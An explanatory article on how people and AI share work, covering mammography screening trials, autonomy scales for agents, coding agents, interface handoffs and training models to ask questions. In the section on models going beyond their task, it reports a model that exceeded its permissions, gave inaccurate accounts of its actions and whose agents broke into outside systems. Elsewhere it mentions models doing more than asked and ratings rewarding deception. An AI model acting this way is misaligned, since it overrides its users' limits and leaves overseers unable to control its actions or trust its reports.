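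Among the first 80,000 women, this procedure required 44 percent fewer readings and found more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the final results, screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. The rest were found within about two years of the screening that missed them. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) reports 82 of these missed cancers with AI and 93 without. That difference could be due to chance, but it was enough to show that the AI procedure wasn't substantially worse. Both procedures were equally good at clearing healthy women.

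The trial involved both augmentation and replacement. In the AI group, software replaced the second radiologist in 92 percent of examinations. The remaining radiologists still made the decision, with better information. Gommers told ecancer that the study doesn't support replacing health professionals, since at least one radiologist still reads every examination. That is true of the profession as a whole, even though software took over most second readings.

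The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show how much the remaining radiologist adds. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI plus one radiologist found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2 percent fewer, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Both met the trial's standard for being no worse than the usual procedure, so the radiologist seems to add something, but perhaps not much.

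Radiologists probably contribute least on low-risk images. In the first Swedish report, they read 30,464 examinations with scores from 1 to 7 and found six cancers, about one for every 5,000 readings. A Spanish trial of 31,301 women let AI clear low-risk examinations by itself while two radiologists read the others with its help. France's Institut national du cancer reports that this cut radiologists' workload by 63.6 percent. The number of cancers found rose by more than 15 percent, but about 14 percent more women were recalled for further tests, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

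AI can increase or reduce people's work, depending on how it is used. In the study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, adding AI as an extra reader increased the number of cancers found but also raised the workload by 6 percent. Using it to decide which examinations needed a second human reader would have cut the workload by up to 44 percent, according to the study's model. Whoever designs the screening procedure chooses between these uses.

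Even a large cut in the number of mammograms radiologists read may have little effect on their jobs. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, estimate that reading screening images takes up 9 percent of radiologists' work at Norway's breast centers. If AI replaced one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram, it would halve that work and save 3.3 of about 71 full-time positions. Breast radiologists are in short supply, so hospitals have other work for them. If AI also led doctors to call back 5.5 percent of women instead of 3.2 percent, the extra examinations would take up more than four and a half positions, which would cancel the saving.

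## Choosing how much the AI does on its own

A team that uses AI for a task must also decide how much the AI does before a person has to act, approve or check its work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose this level of autonomy separately from what the AI is capable of. For example, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action, while a simple program has a lot if it runs calculations in the background all day without supervision.

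They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends largely on the tools an agent can use. The calculating program has high autonomy but low agency, because it can only calculate. A developer worried about what an agent might do can therefore take away some of its tools, make it check in more often, or both.

Capability still limits how much a team can let a model do on its own, because it isn't sensible to give a weak model a hard task without supervision. If the model is strong, the team can choose to have it do less on its own than it could.

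### Older scales of automation

Engineers faced this choice long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's autonomy scales back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978 for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1, the person does everything. At level 2, the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5, it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. At level 7, it acts and then always tells the person, at level 8 it tells them only if they ask, and at level 9 it tells them only if it decides to. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores the person.

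In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens pointed out that a system can have a different level of automation at each of four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. The Swedish mammography procedure, for example, automated part of the analysis but left the decisions to radiologists.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define their five levels by the role left to the user. The user is whoever makes the request, usually a person but sometimes another AI agent.

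| Level | User's role | Who plans and does the work | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work, and the agent helps on request or offers suggestions | Controls the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and both work, often at the same time | Edits the agent's work or takes it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences | Gives feedback, pauses the agent, requests changes |
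| 4 | Approver | The agent does the work and contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs permission | Approves, rejects, or supplies something missing, such as a password |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision | Reads a log or shuts the agent off |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a research request, keeping the model, its tools and the computer the same at every level. The same approach works for an invented example in which a company lawyer has to compare a 40-page supply contract with the company's usual terms and send comments to the supplier.

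As an operator, the lawyer reads the contract and decides what needs attention. The lawyer might highlight the liability clause and ask how it differs from the usual wording. The agent might offer to search old contracts for similar clauses, but it doesn't start until the lawyer accepts. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for high-stakes work that takes a lot of expertise, and for people who are still learning, such as trainee lawyers.

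As a collaborator, the lawyer revises the agent's draft plan. The lawyer handles the clauses on liability and termination and leaves the definitions and payment terms to the agent. They work in a shared document, where the lawyer can rewrite the agent's comments. If the agent starts citing clauses that don't exist, the lawyer can take over its part.

At level 3, the agent reviews the whole contract and consults the lawyer about things it can't find in the documents, such as how badly the company needs this supplier. The lawyer can comment on the draft, pause the agent and have it redo a section, but may not be able to edit the draft directly.

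At level 4, the lawyer sets rules before the work starts, such as that nothing goes to the supplier without approval. The agent then decides what position to take on every clause. It contacts the lawyer if it needs a password for the contract archive, and again when the comments are ready to send. It chooses a limit on liability and asks for a yes or no, rather than asking what limit the company could accept, as a level 3 agent would. Feng and colleagues think this level suits work with many small, low-stakes decisions, which may not describe a supply contract. They also worry that users will approve things without reading them.

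At level 5, the lawyer can only watch. If the archive is locked, the agent finds a way to do without it, and it sends the comments to the supplier when it finishes. Feng and colleagues think the risks of this level probably outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think it may be justified in closed environments, where mistakes can't affect the outside world, and in work so complex that a person's input would make the result worse.

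At level 1, the lawyer still does the review, and the AI augments that work. By level 4, the AI has automated the review, and the lawyer has only the much smaller task of approving it.

### What the label leaves out

Level names can be misleading because different scales can use the same name for different arrangements. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of rival scales, includes one by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is the "consultant" at level 2 and does nothing until a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant at level 3, and the agent runs the project. A buyer who hears that a product works "at the consultant level" could expect either. Another scale in the survey counts how many tasks a system can automate, so its lower levels give little idea of how much say the user has.

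Real products also combine features from different levels. A coding agent may never ask for permission, like a level 5 agent, while its user can stop it at any time and edit the code it writes, as at level 2. A buyer would learn more from asking what the software can do without approval, whether the user can see what it is doing, and whether the user can stop it, take over and undo the result than from asking for its level.

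Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body test agents and certify the highest level of autonomy at which each one operates. The tester would first run the agent without any help from a user, then add help step by step until it succeeds often enough. An agent that needs less help would get a higher level. This test seems to undercut their own distinction between autonomy and capability, because a better model needs less help even if the product's design hasn't changed. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* instead proposes scoring the code that runs the agent, which is cheaper and avoids the risks of running it. Feng and colleagues object that code alone doesn't capture how the agent and its user interact.

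### From copilots to agents in programming

Programming tools have moved furthest from copilots toward agents. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared the main products of spring 2025. Agents such as Devin, OpenHands and Claude Code could create files, run programs and revise their own work, unlike copilots such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor.

Copilots and agents were already merging. In a June 2025 talk, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described Cursor as having an "autonomy slider". A programmer could accept a suggested line, ask for changes to a selected passage or a whole file, or let the AI work across the entire project. Researchers classed Cursor as a copilot, but it could also act as an agent if the user chose that setting.

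Use of agents has grown quickly. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code users averaged 20 hours a week with it.

As of February 2026, Claude Code's default settings required the user to approve each action, but users could turn on full auto-approve. The default matters most for new users, who may not know what other settings exist or what could go wrong.

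### A copilot and an agent compared

Chen and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison of the two forms. They recruited 20 students who used GitHub Copilot at least once a week and had never used a coding agent. Each student spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with the coding agent OpenHands, in random order, on the same type of task. Some students fixed bugs in real software, some added features to it, and others collected data from the web and analyzed it. The researchers chose problems that existing agents had failed to solve alone.

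| | With Copilot | With OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 25% | 60% |
| Student's own time per correct task | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time, including the agent's work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The agent didn't finish any sooner, but it needed only half as much of the student's time. Part of the saving came from setup, which OpenHands did itself. Students using Copilot had to install the right version of the programming language and other components before they could run anything, which took one of them about eight minutes. Students also found the agent less mentally taxing, and most of them strongly agreed that it let them do things they couldn't do before.

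Fifty-five percent of the students said they understood Copilot's output better than OpenHands', but with only 20 students this result could be due to chance. One student said Copilot's errors helped them follow what had changed. Another asked OpenHands why a task needed ten new files with more than 1,000 lines each. The students rated OpenHands as more competent than a human programmer, but overall they preferred to keep using Copilot.

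The study is small, and three of its four researchers were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. It also used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which newer models have long surpassed. The large difference in completed tasks is still good evidence that an agent can help people do more than a copilot can, at least on problems that need a lot of setup and searching. It is weaker evidence of complementarity. The students may have helped the agent solve problems it had failed on alone, but an agent that fails once can succeed on a second try, and no group in the study let the agent work by itself.

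### A model that worked better alone

A year later, some people at Anthropic saw less benefit from a much stronger model when they worked with it step by step. In May 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines announced a system for real-time conversation and argued that AI companies build their models and interfaces mainly for autonomous work. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* supports this claim by quoting "a recent frontier model card", replacing the model's name with "[our model]".

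Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing and behavior, describes how the model performed when people inside the company used it for programming. In "hands-on-keyboard" use, where a person works with the model continuously, "the benefits of the model were less clear", and some users found it too slow. It did better when they gave it a goal and a way to check progress, then came back later.

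Thinking Machines concludes that people drop out of the work because "the interface has no room for them", even when the work still needs them. The passage from Anthropic supports a narrower point about speed. Users complained that the model was slow, and a slow model is annoying to work with but fine to leave running. Anthropic gives no measurements, and Thinking Machines has a competing product to promote. Still, a company that wanted a good copilot would have reason to make the model faster, whereas one that wanted a good agent could accept the delay.

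The rest of Anthropic's account also makes constant autonomy look less attractive. The model's mistakes were subtler and took longer to find, and it occasionally did more than its user had asked. Several engineers said the bottleneck was now their ability to check its work and steer it.

### What people do with the controls

Users can change how much autonomy an agent has, and many give it more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent.

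Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

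That is plausible, but more interruptions per turn don't necessarily mean closer supervision. For example, if a new user interrupts 5 of every 100 turns and each turn contains 5 actions, there is one interruption for every 100 actions. If an experienced user interrupts 9 of every 100 turns but each turn contains 20 actions, there is only one for every 222 actions. The figures also don't show that experience changed people's habits, since those who go on to use Claude Code hundreds of times may have been more trusting from the start. Nor do they show whether approving or interrupting catches the important errors.

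The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was steady across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that more capable models weren't the only cause. Users may have become more trusting or taken on bigger projects, and the product improved. This fits Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy and capability can change separately.

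Anthropic says that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by the testing organization METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, about half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Someone who needs the work to be right more often than that has good reason to keep checking it.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't see what happened outside its own systems. People were involved in 87 percent of actions in the simplest work but 67 percent in the most complex. Requiring approval for every step by default gives users the most control, but it is least practical on the biggest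 jobs because they have the most steps.

### The case for letting it run

The main argument for high autonomy is that people's time is scarce. In the OpenHands study, a correct task took 27.9 minutes but only 12.5 minutes of the student's time, so one person could in principle run two agents at once and finish twice as much. The study didn't test this, and switching between tasks takes time and attention. But some of Mythos Preview's early testers said that for the first time they could "set and forget" tasks lasting many hours. The model also split up research among other agents that worked in parallel, which would be hard if a person had to approve each step.

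Autonomy can also spare people the tasks they most want to get rid of. Few programmers, for example, would miss installing software components. Vaccaro and colleagues' reviews also suggest that when the AI is better at a task than the person, a person who keeps intervening may make the result worse.

The main risk is that errors build up. In another invented example, an agent gets each of 20 steps right 98 percent of the time and never notices its own mistakes. It gets all 20 right only about 67 percent of the time. If a person checks after step 10 and fixes every mistake so far, the final result is right about 82 percent of the time. An agent that catches its own errors needs this check less, and Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was better at catching them than Anthropic's earlier models.

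The right level of autonomy depends on the task. Anthropic's engineers could leave Mythos Preview to work toward a programming goal for hours, but they couldn't leave it to handle failures in live systems, where it often mistook correlation for causation. A single setting for the whole product would have been too cautious for programming or too loose for handling failures.

### When a model goes beyond its task

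These choices assume that the model stays within the limits people set. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. But *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests, which measured whether it stayed within its permissions and whether it told people accurately what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that it was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

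*OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes a statement by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that the company had to find the right line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a model runs into difficulty. A model that gives up at the first obstacle makes a poor agent, but one that tries every workaround may take actions its user didn't want.

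Training also determines how much an AI does on its own. The programmer Simon Willison called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 "relentlessly proactive" after two days with it, because it would use almost any trick to reach its goal. A product team that switches to such a model gets a more autonomous product even without changing any settings.

The team can protect itself by enforcing important limits in software. If the lawyer's agent has no access to email, it can't email the supplier, whereas an instruction not to do so works only if the model follows it. But even enforced limits can fail. Before shelving the model, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into outside systems, including an Australian health statistics site.

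## Designing the handoffs between person and AI

Whether a lawyer's knowledge gets into a contract depends on the handoffs, the points where control or information passes between the person and the AI. A software limit can stop an agent from emailing a supplier, but it can't add that knowledge. Two products with the same level of autonomy can handle handoffs very differently.

Two research prototypes cover most of the handoffs in an ordinary task. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source Microsoft system in which a lead agent draws up a plan and assigns its steps to other agents that browse the web, write code or handle files. The lead agent treats the user as a member of the team. Twelve people tried the system for an hour, running three jobs at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out whether a family would save money with annual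 aquarium passes. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a document editor in which scientists plan and carry out literature research with an agent. Both systems used OpenAI models that are now well out of date, so their lessons about interfaces should stay useful for longer than their performance scores.

### Agreeing on the goal

An agent that misunderstands a request can spend hours on the wrong job, so it's best to catch the misunderstanding before it starts. Magentic-UI's lead agent first judges whether a request is clear and asks a question if it isn't. Some users thought it should have asked more. For one participant, it priced aquarium tickets on the assumption that they didn't live in Washington State. Another, who wanted restaurant recommendations, wished it had first asked about budget and diet. Two people preferred to get several questions at once rather than one at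 a time throughout the task.

The worst design buries the agent's assumptions in its answer. If a question isn't worth the user's time, the agent can state its assumption before it begins or attempt less of the task. LookOut, an email assistant that Horvitz described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), opened the user's calendar and filled in an appointment when a message seemed to propose a meeting. If it couldn't work out the day and time, it showed the most relevant week and left the user to choose.

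### Editing the plan

Magentic-UI then shows its plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the list, ask for changes in a message or request a new plan, and no step runs until the user accepts the plan. This lets people add what they know. For example, an agent asked to buy a laptop charger might plan to search Amazon, while the user knows that only the manufacturer sells the official one. Mozannar and colleagues could have had the system write its plans as computer programs, which would have allowed more complicated instructions, but fewer people could have read them.

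Participants often edited plans to add their own preferences. They disliked wordy plans that packed several ideas into one step, and three complained that the system didn't take their changes into account. Some also found it excessive to have to approve the revised plan after requesting a change.

Another weakness of fixing a plan at the start is that people often discover what they want by seeing the first results. Cocoa therefore lets them move back and forth between planning and doing. A researcher highlights a question in a document, and the agent proposes several plans. The researcher picks one and can assign each step to the agent or to themselves. They can run the steps one at a time or all together, and the agent stops at any step assigned to the researcher. They can also correct a step's output, such as by removing irrelevant papers, before the next step uses it. If an edit makes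 later steps pointless, Cocoa replaces them, although some users wanted to keep the old ones for reference.

Sixteen researchers used questions from their own projects to try Cocoa, which lets people edit an AI agent's plan and do steps themselves, and an ordinary chat window with the same underlying agent. They gave Cocoa a median of 4 out of 5 for how easily they could steer it, compared with 3 for the chat window, and none of them rated Cocoa lower. With Cocoa, they spent 34 percent of the session only inspecting output, down from 54 percent with the chat window, and 15 percent correcting output or doing steps themselves, up from 3 percent. They edited about a third of the plan steps. But they didn't rate Cocoa's results as more useful, and nobody else judged the quality of the work. The study is decent evidence that editable plans give people more control, but not that they lead to better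 research.

In the lab, most participants gave the agent every step, partly because they were curious and short of time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on real projects and kept more steps for themselves, such as close reading, running experiments and developing arguments. One often kept the last step, where the project's main new idea came in, because nobody had done it before and the agent couldn't be trusted with it. A company that divides work between people and an agent after a short demonstration could easily give the agent too much.

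### When to ask and when to act

Asking the user about everything saves no time, but an agent that never asks will sometimes make a serious mistake. Horvitz's LookOut calculated whether to ask. It estimated from an email's text how likely the user was to want help with scheduling, then chose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. LookOut did nothing if the user was unlikely to want help, asked if the probability was intermediate, and went ahead if it was high.

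An agent in the middle of a task has a simpler choice, because the user has already requested the work. Suppose that getting a step right is worth *B*, an error costs *L*, asking costs *c* in time and attention, and the person always answers correctly. If the agent's chance of error is *q*, the two options have these average values:

- Acting alone is worth (1 − *q*)*B* − *qL*, which equals *B* − *q*(*B* + *L*).
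- Asking first is worth *B* − *c*.

The agent should therefore act alone only when *q*(*B* + *L*) < *c*, or equivalently when *q* < *c*/(*B* + *L*). The sum includes *B* because an error loses the benefit as well as doing damage.

In an invented example, *B* is 10, *L* is 90 and *c* is 2, so the limit is 2/100, or 2 percent. If *L*, the loss from an error, is only 10, the limit rises to 2/20, or 10 percent. An agent that is wrong 5 percent of the time should therefore ask when the loss is 90 and go ahead when it is 10.

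The rule works only if the agent is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. An overconfident agent can fail to ask when it most needs to. Suppose it puts its chance of error at 1 percent when the true figure is 5 percent. With *L* at 90, it will act alone, because 1 percent is below the 2 percent limit. It will gain 5 on average, when asking would have gained 8.

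Tired or distracted people sometimes answer wrongly, and the 2 percent limit assumes they never do. If the person answers wrongly 5 percent of the time, and a wrong answer leads to the same error, the limit rises to 7 percent. An agent that is wrong 6 percent of the time should then go ahead without asking, which is a worrying result. Horvitz pointed out that unwanted help is more disruptive when someone is concentrating on another task, and the same must be true of questions. LookOut allowed for this by waiting longer before offering help with a long email, because people took longer to read one. If nobody answered its question, it went away.

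When nobody can undo an error, *L* becomes very large or impossible to estimate. If *L* were 9,990 in the example, the agent could act alone only if it made fewer than one error in 5,000 attempts. Few teams will have tested a particular action often enough to confirm such a low error rate. It is therefore safer to require approval for actions that can't be undone, however high the model's confidence is.

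Magentic-UI uses a written instruction instead of calculating when to ask the user. Its lead agent is told to try the other agents first and to ask only if a task needs clarification or the agents get stuck. Mozannar and colleagues chose the wording by trying the system out, because they had no data on when a question would have been worthwhile. Developers can also train a model to ask at the right time, but they need some way to score its questions.

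To test the effect of human help, the Microsoft team used a language model to simulate the user on 162 research questions from a benchmark called GAIA. Magentic-UI alone answered 30.3 percent correctly. With a simulated user that had notes on how to solve each problem, it answered 51.9 percent correctly, although it asked for help on only 10 percent of the questions.

Besides answering a few questions, the simulated user commented on the plans, and on 18 percent of the tasks it supplied the final answer because Magentic-UI hadn't produced one. Those answers alone could account for most of the gain. The team calls the result a lower bound on the value of human help, since real people can step in at any time. But real people can also overlook a question or be busy, so the result could equally overstate that value.

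### Approving risky steps

Magentic-UI has an "action guard" that checks every action before an agent carries it out. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, and scrolling down a page never does. Clicking a button is a "maybe" because it could open a menu or pay for a pizza. For "maybe" actions, a separate language model judges whether each one needs approval.

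Participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Half saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, which is easy to undo, though two others preferred more approvals than strictly necessary. People who get too many requests about trivial steps may stop reading them.

The form of the approval request matters too. Magentic-UI let users approve or reject an action, and four participants wanted a third option to change the plan at that point. This makes sense because someone who sees the wrong pizza in the cart wants to correct the order, and rejecting the payment only stops the purchase. A good approval request would show exactly what the AI is about to do, what the user can't undo, and how to change the action.

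### Interrupting the AI

People can only interrupt usefully if they know what the AI is doing. Smashing Magazine's *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)* (2026) describes an insurance company whose agent assessed accident claims. Customers uploaded photographs and a police report, then saw only the words "Calculating Claim Status" for a minute. They couldn't tell whether the agent had read the report, which contained mitigating circumstances. A message naming each document as the agent reviewed it would have helped them decide whether to step in.

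Users may also see a problem without being able to fix it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) treats monitoring an agent in real time and steering it as separate practices. Magentic-UI supports both by showing the agent's browser live and letting the user pause the work, use the same browser and hand control back, but it was less good at changing course. After adding an option, one participant complained that the agent seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four participants wanted to correct an earlier step and rerun the task from there, because they had been looking at something else when the mistake happened.

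People will often leave AI to work in the background. Many participants said they would want to run tasks this way, and one thought that watching the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". A red dot showed when a task needed their attention, but some participants who came back later struggled to work out what had happened. Two suggested a short summary of where each task stood.

Thinking Machines wants to build interruption into the model itself. Most chat systems take turns, so the model receives no new input while it is answering. The company's interaction model, announced in May 2026, works in "micro-turns" of 200 milliseconds, each of which takes in a slice of sound, video and text and produces a slice of speech or text. It can therefore hear an objection while it is still talking, or speak up when it sees something go wrong. A mechanic with both hands in an engine could say "no, the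 other valve" without waiting for the instructions to finish.

A model that replies this fast has little time to reason, so it passes longer work, such as web searches or hard problems, to a second model in the background. The two models share a record of the conversation. The fast model keeps talking and listening, and brings the results into the conversation when they arrive.

*Built-In Conversational Interactivity* (2026) and VentureBeat report the company's own comparison with two rival voice models. The rivals ran on their fastest settings for the first two rows and on slower settings that allow more reasoning for the last row.

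| Test | Thinking Machines | OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before replying | 0.40 seconds | 1.18 seconds | 0.57 seconds |
| Score for handling interruptions and background speech | 77.8 | 46.8 | 54.3 |
| Spoken conversations in which the model met every requirement | 43.4% | 48.5% | 36.1% |

The model is clearly quicker and better at handling interruptions, but somewhat worse than OpenAI's at meeting all of a speaker's requirements. None of these tests measures whether people get more or better work done with it. The company seems aware of this gap. Eight days after the announcement, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) offered outside researchers $100,000 each for projects such as testing real-time interaction in real-world uses and finding ways for people to steer agents during long tasks. So far,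 it is only a reasonable guess that faster conversation makes an AI easier to correct.

### Returning the results

When Magentic-UI finishes, it gives the user an answer and a record of each step, including screenshots and any code. Participants differed in how closely they checked this record. One reviewed the code and every screenshot, while another glanced at the results as they appeared. One noticed that the system had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that was good enough. Another saw that the aquarium prices came from somewhere other than the official site and trusted them anyway. Several found the text too long and wanted screenshots with the important parts marked. A complete record is of little use if checking it takes as long as doing the job, so a good result shows the evidence for each claim next to the claim.

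Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, think that displaying an AI's intermediate steps isn't enough. Developers mostly judge AI by its final output, and the steps may make no sense to a person. The two propose "white-box agents", which would show their sources, assumptions, methods, uncertainties and intermediate work in a form that people in the field can understand and change.

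Unger and Narayanan offer a thought experiment about programming. Programmers write source code, which people can read and edit, and other software compiles it into a file of machine instructions, which people can hardly read. They imagine a world without open-source software, in which developers had to train coding agents to produce the compiled file directly. A programmer could run the result but couldn't easily inspect it, fix one part or build on it. They think programmers would find such agents dystopian, and that the agents would replace programmers instead of amplifying their abilities. They argue that many other professions are in roughly this position now, and they want an equivalent of source code for each.

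The thought experiment is a good argument that the form of the output affects who can still take part, but a weaker one about jobs. Real coding agents produce readable code, and an employer can still use them to manage with fewer programmers.

White-box agents also need training data that most professions lack. Public code repositories record each revision of a program, whereas a finished painting doesn't show the sketches and corrections behind it. Developers would need similar "process traces" from law, medicine and other fields. Unger and Narayanan admit that companies are already rushing to collect these records, often to automate the work. They name Mercor, which specializes in gathering such records, and Meta, which they accuse of studying its own employees "the better to replace them".

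A record that helps a person check an agent can also help train that person's replacement. Magentic-UI has a small version of this problem. After a task, the user can have it turn the record, including the user's own corrections, into a saved plan that the agents can run again. This spares the user from explaining the same thing twice, but it puts some of the user's know-how into a file that others could reuse. Magentic-UI lets the user choose whether to save the plan, but in a workplace the employer may make that choice, so workers have good reason to ask who keeps the records and whether anyone may train on them.

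### Taking over when the AI fails

If Cocoa's agent hits an error or finds no papers, the system alerts the researcher, who can have the agent try again or do the step by hand. The agent then continues from the researcher's work. Magentic-UI also lets the user take over the browser, for example to pass a test that websites use to keep out bots, though two participants still couldn't get past some of these tests. In a bad design, the user gets an error message and has to start again, perhaps without knowing whether the agent has already placed an order.

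These takeovers all depend on someone noticing the failure. Magentic-UI attempted 53 web puzzles that each revealed a password once solved, so it could detect when it hadn't succeeded, and it revised its plan on about half of them. Most real tasks have no such signal, so an agent may present a wrong answer as correct and give the user no reason to take over.

A long run can be a sign that an agent is failing. On a separate set of web tasks, Magentic-UI's successful runs took a median of 114 seconds, while its unsuccessful runs took 237, probably because it kept trying new approaches. A designer could have the agent report back when a task runs unusually long and summarize what it has tried and what it has already changed. This would not catch an agent that goes wrong quickly.

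## Training models to work with people

A model will rarely ask its user questions if its training never rewarded asking, even if the interface makes it easy to ask. The usual ways of scoring a model in training favor one that works alone.

### Why a question earns nothing

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's replies, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. They normally judge one reply at a time, without seeing how the conversation turns out. The other common method uses a program to check finished work, for example by running tests on code.

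Suppose a checker scores a single reply from a model, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A user's request is vague, and the model has a 20 percent chance of answering correctly if it goes with its best guess at the meaning. Guessing scores 0.2 on average. Asking what the user meant scores 0, and so does giving a hint that leaves the last step to the user. Guessing would still score higher than either if it worked only once in 100 tries.

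Human raters can prefer a clarifying question, but an answer that looks complete tends to be rated higher. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated user who wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply assumes the user wants everything in lowercase and common words removed, and supplies the program at once. The other first asks what the user needs. A language model judging helpfulness preferred the program. Both replies scored 0 on automatic tests, because the program was wrong and the question contained no code. But the conversation that began with questions ended with a program that passed every test, while the other program was still wrong after the user had corrected it.

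Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that training on ratings of single replies can also reward deception, because raters sometimes approve of an unhelpful reply that fooled them.

### Scoring the rest of the conversation

Wu and colleagues score a reply by how the whole conversation is likely to turn out. For a reply *m*, their "multiturn-aware reward" is:

MR(*m*) = E[*R*(the conversation so far, *m*, and the turns that follow)]

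E stands for the expected value over the ways the conversation might continue. *R* is the score for a complete conversation:

*R* = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success measures the final product against a reference, such as the correct answer to a math problem. The middle term penalizes each token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that the user has to read or write. λ sets the penalty per token, and the total penalty never exceeds 1. For interactivity, another language model rates the conversation from 0 to 1 for how engaging it was.

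Training needs far more conversations than people could supply, so a user simulator takes their place. The simulator is a language model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, instructed to play the user. It is given the user's goal, which the model in training isn't, and it imitates the style of the user's earlier messages. It plays out only the next few turns to save computing power, and looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between computing power and results.

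In an invented example, a user asks for an announcement of an office move without saying whether it is for customers or staff. A rater who sees only the first reply gives 0.7 to a polished announcement for customers and 0.3 to a question about the audience. The simulator then continues the conversation from each reply twice, once as a user who wanted the customer version and once as one who wanted the staff version. The table leaves out interactivity to keep the arithmetic short.

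| First reply | What the user wanted | Task success | Charge for length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement for customers | Customer version | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Announcement for customers | Staff version | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Question about the audience | Customer version | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Question about the audience | Staff version | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The immediate announcement now averages 0.30 and the question 0.68, so training favors the question. Which reply scores better depends on how often the guess is right. If 88 percent of users wanted the customer version, the two replies would tie at 0.68, and above that percentage the model should write the announcement at once. The model learns through practice the same trade-off that Horvitz's email assistant calculated.

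Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, in this way. At each point in a practice conversation, a model wrote several replies, the simulator continued from each, and the reward ranked them, so nobody had to label any data by hand. The researchers first trained Llama on a set of these conversations, either by having it imitate the top-ranked replies or by showing it pairs of better and worse ones. They then had Llama take part in the simulations and learn from its own latest replies.

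They compared the result with the original model and with the same model under instructions to ask questions.

| Test with simulated users | Original model | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the article the user had in mind, out of 100 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Documents: interactivity, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Programming: share of solutions that passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
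| Hard math problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
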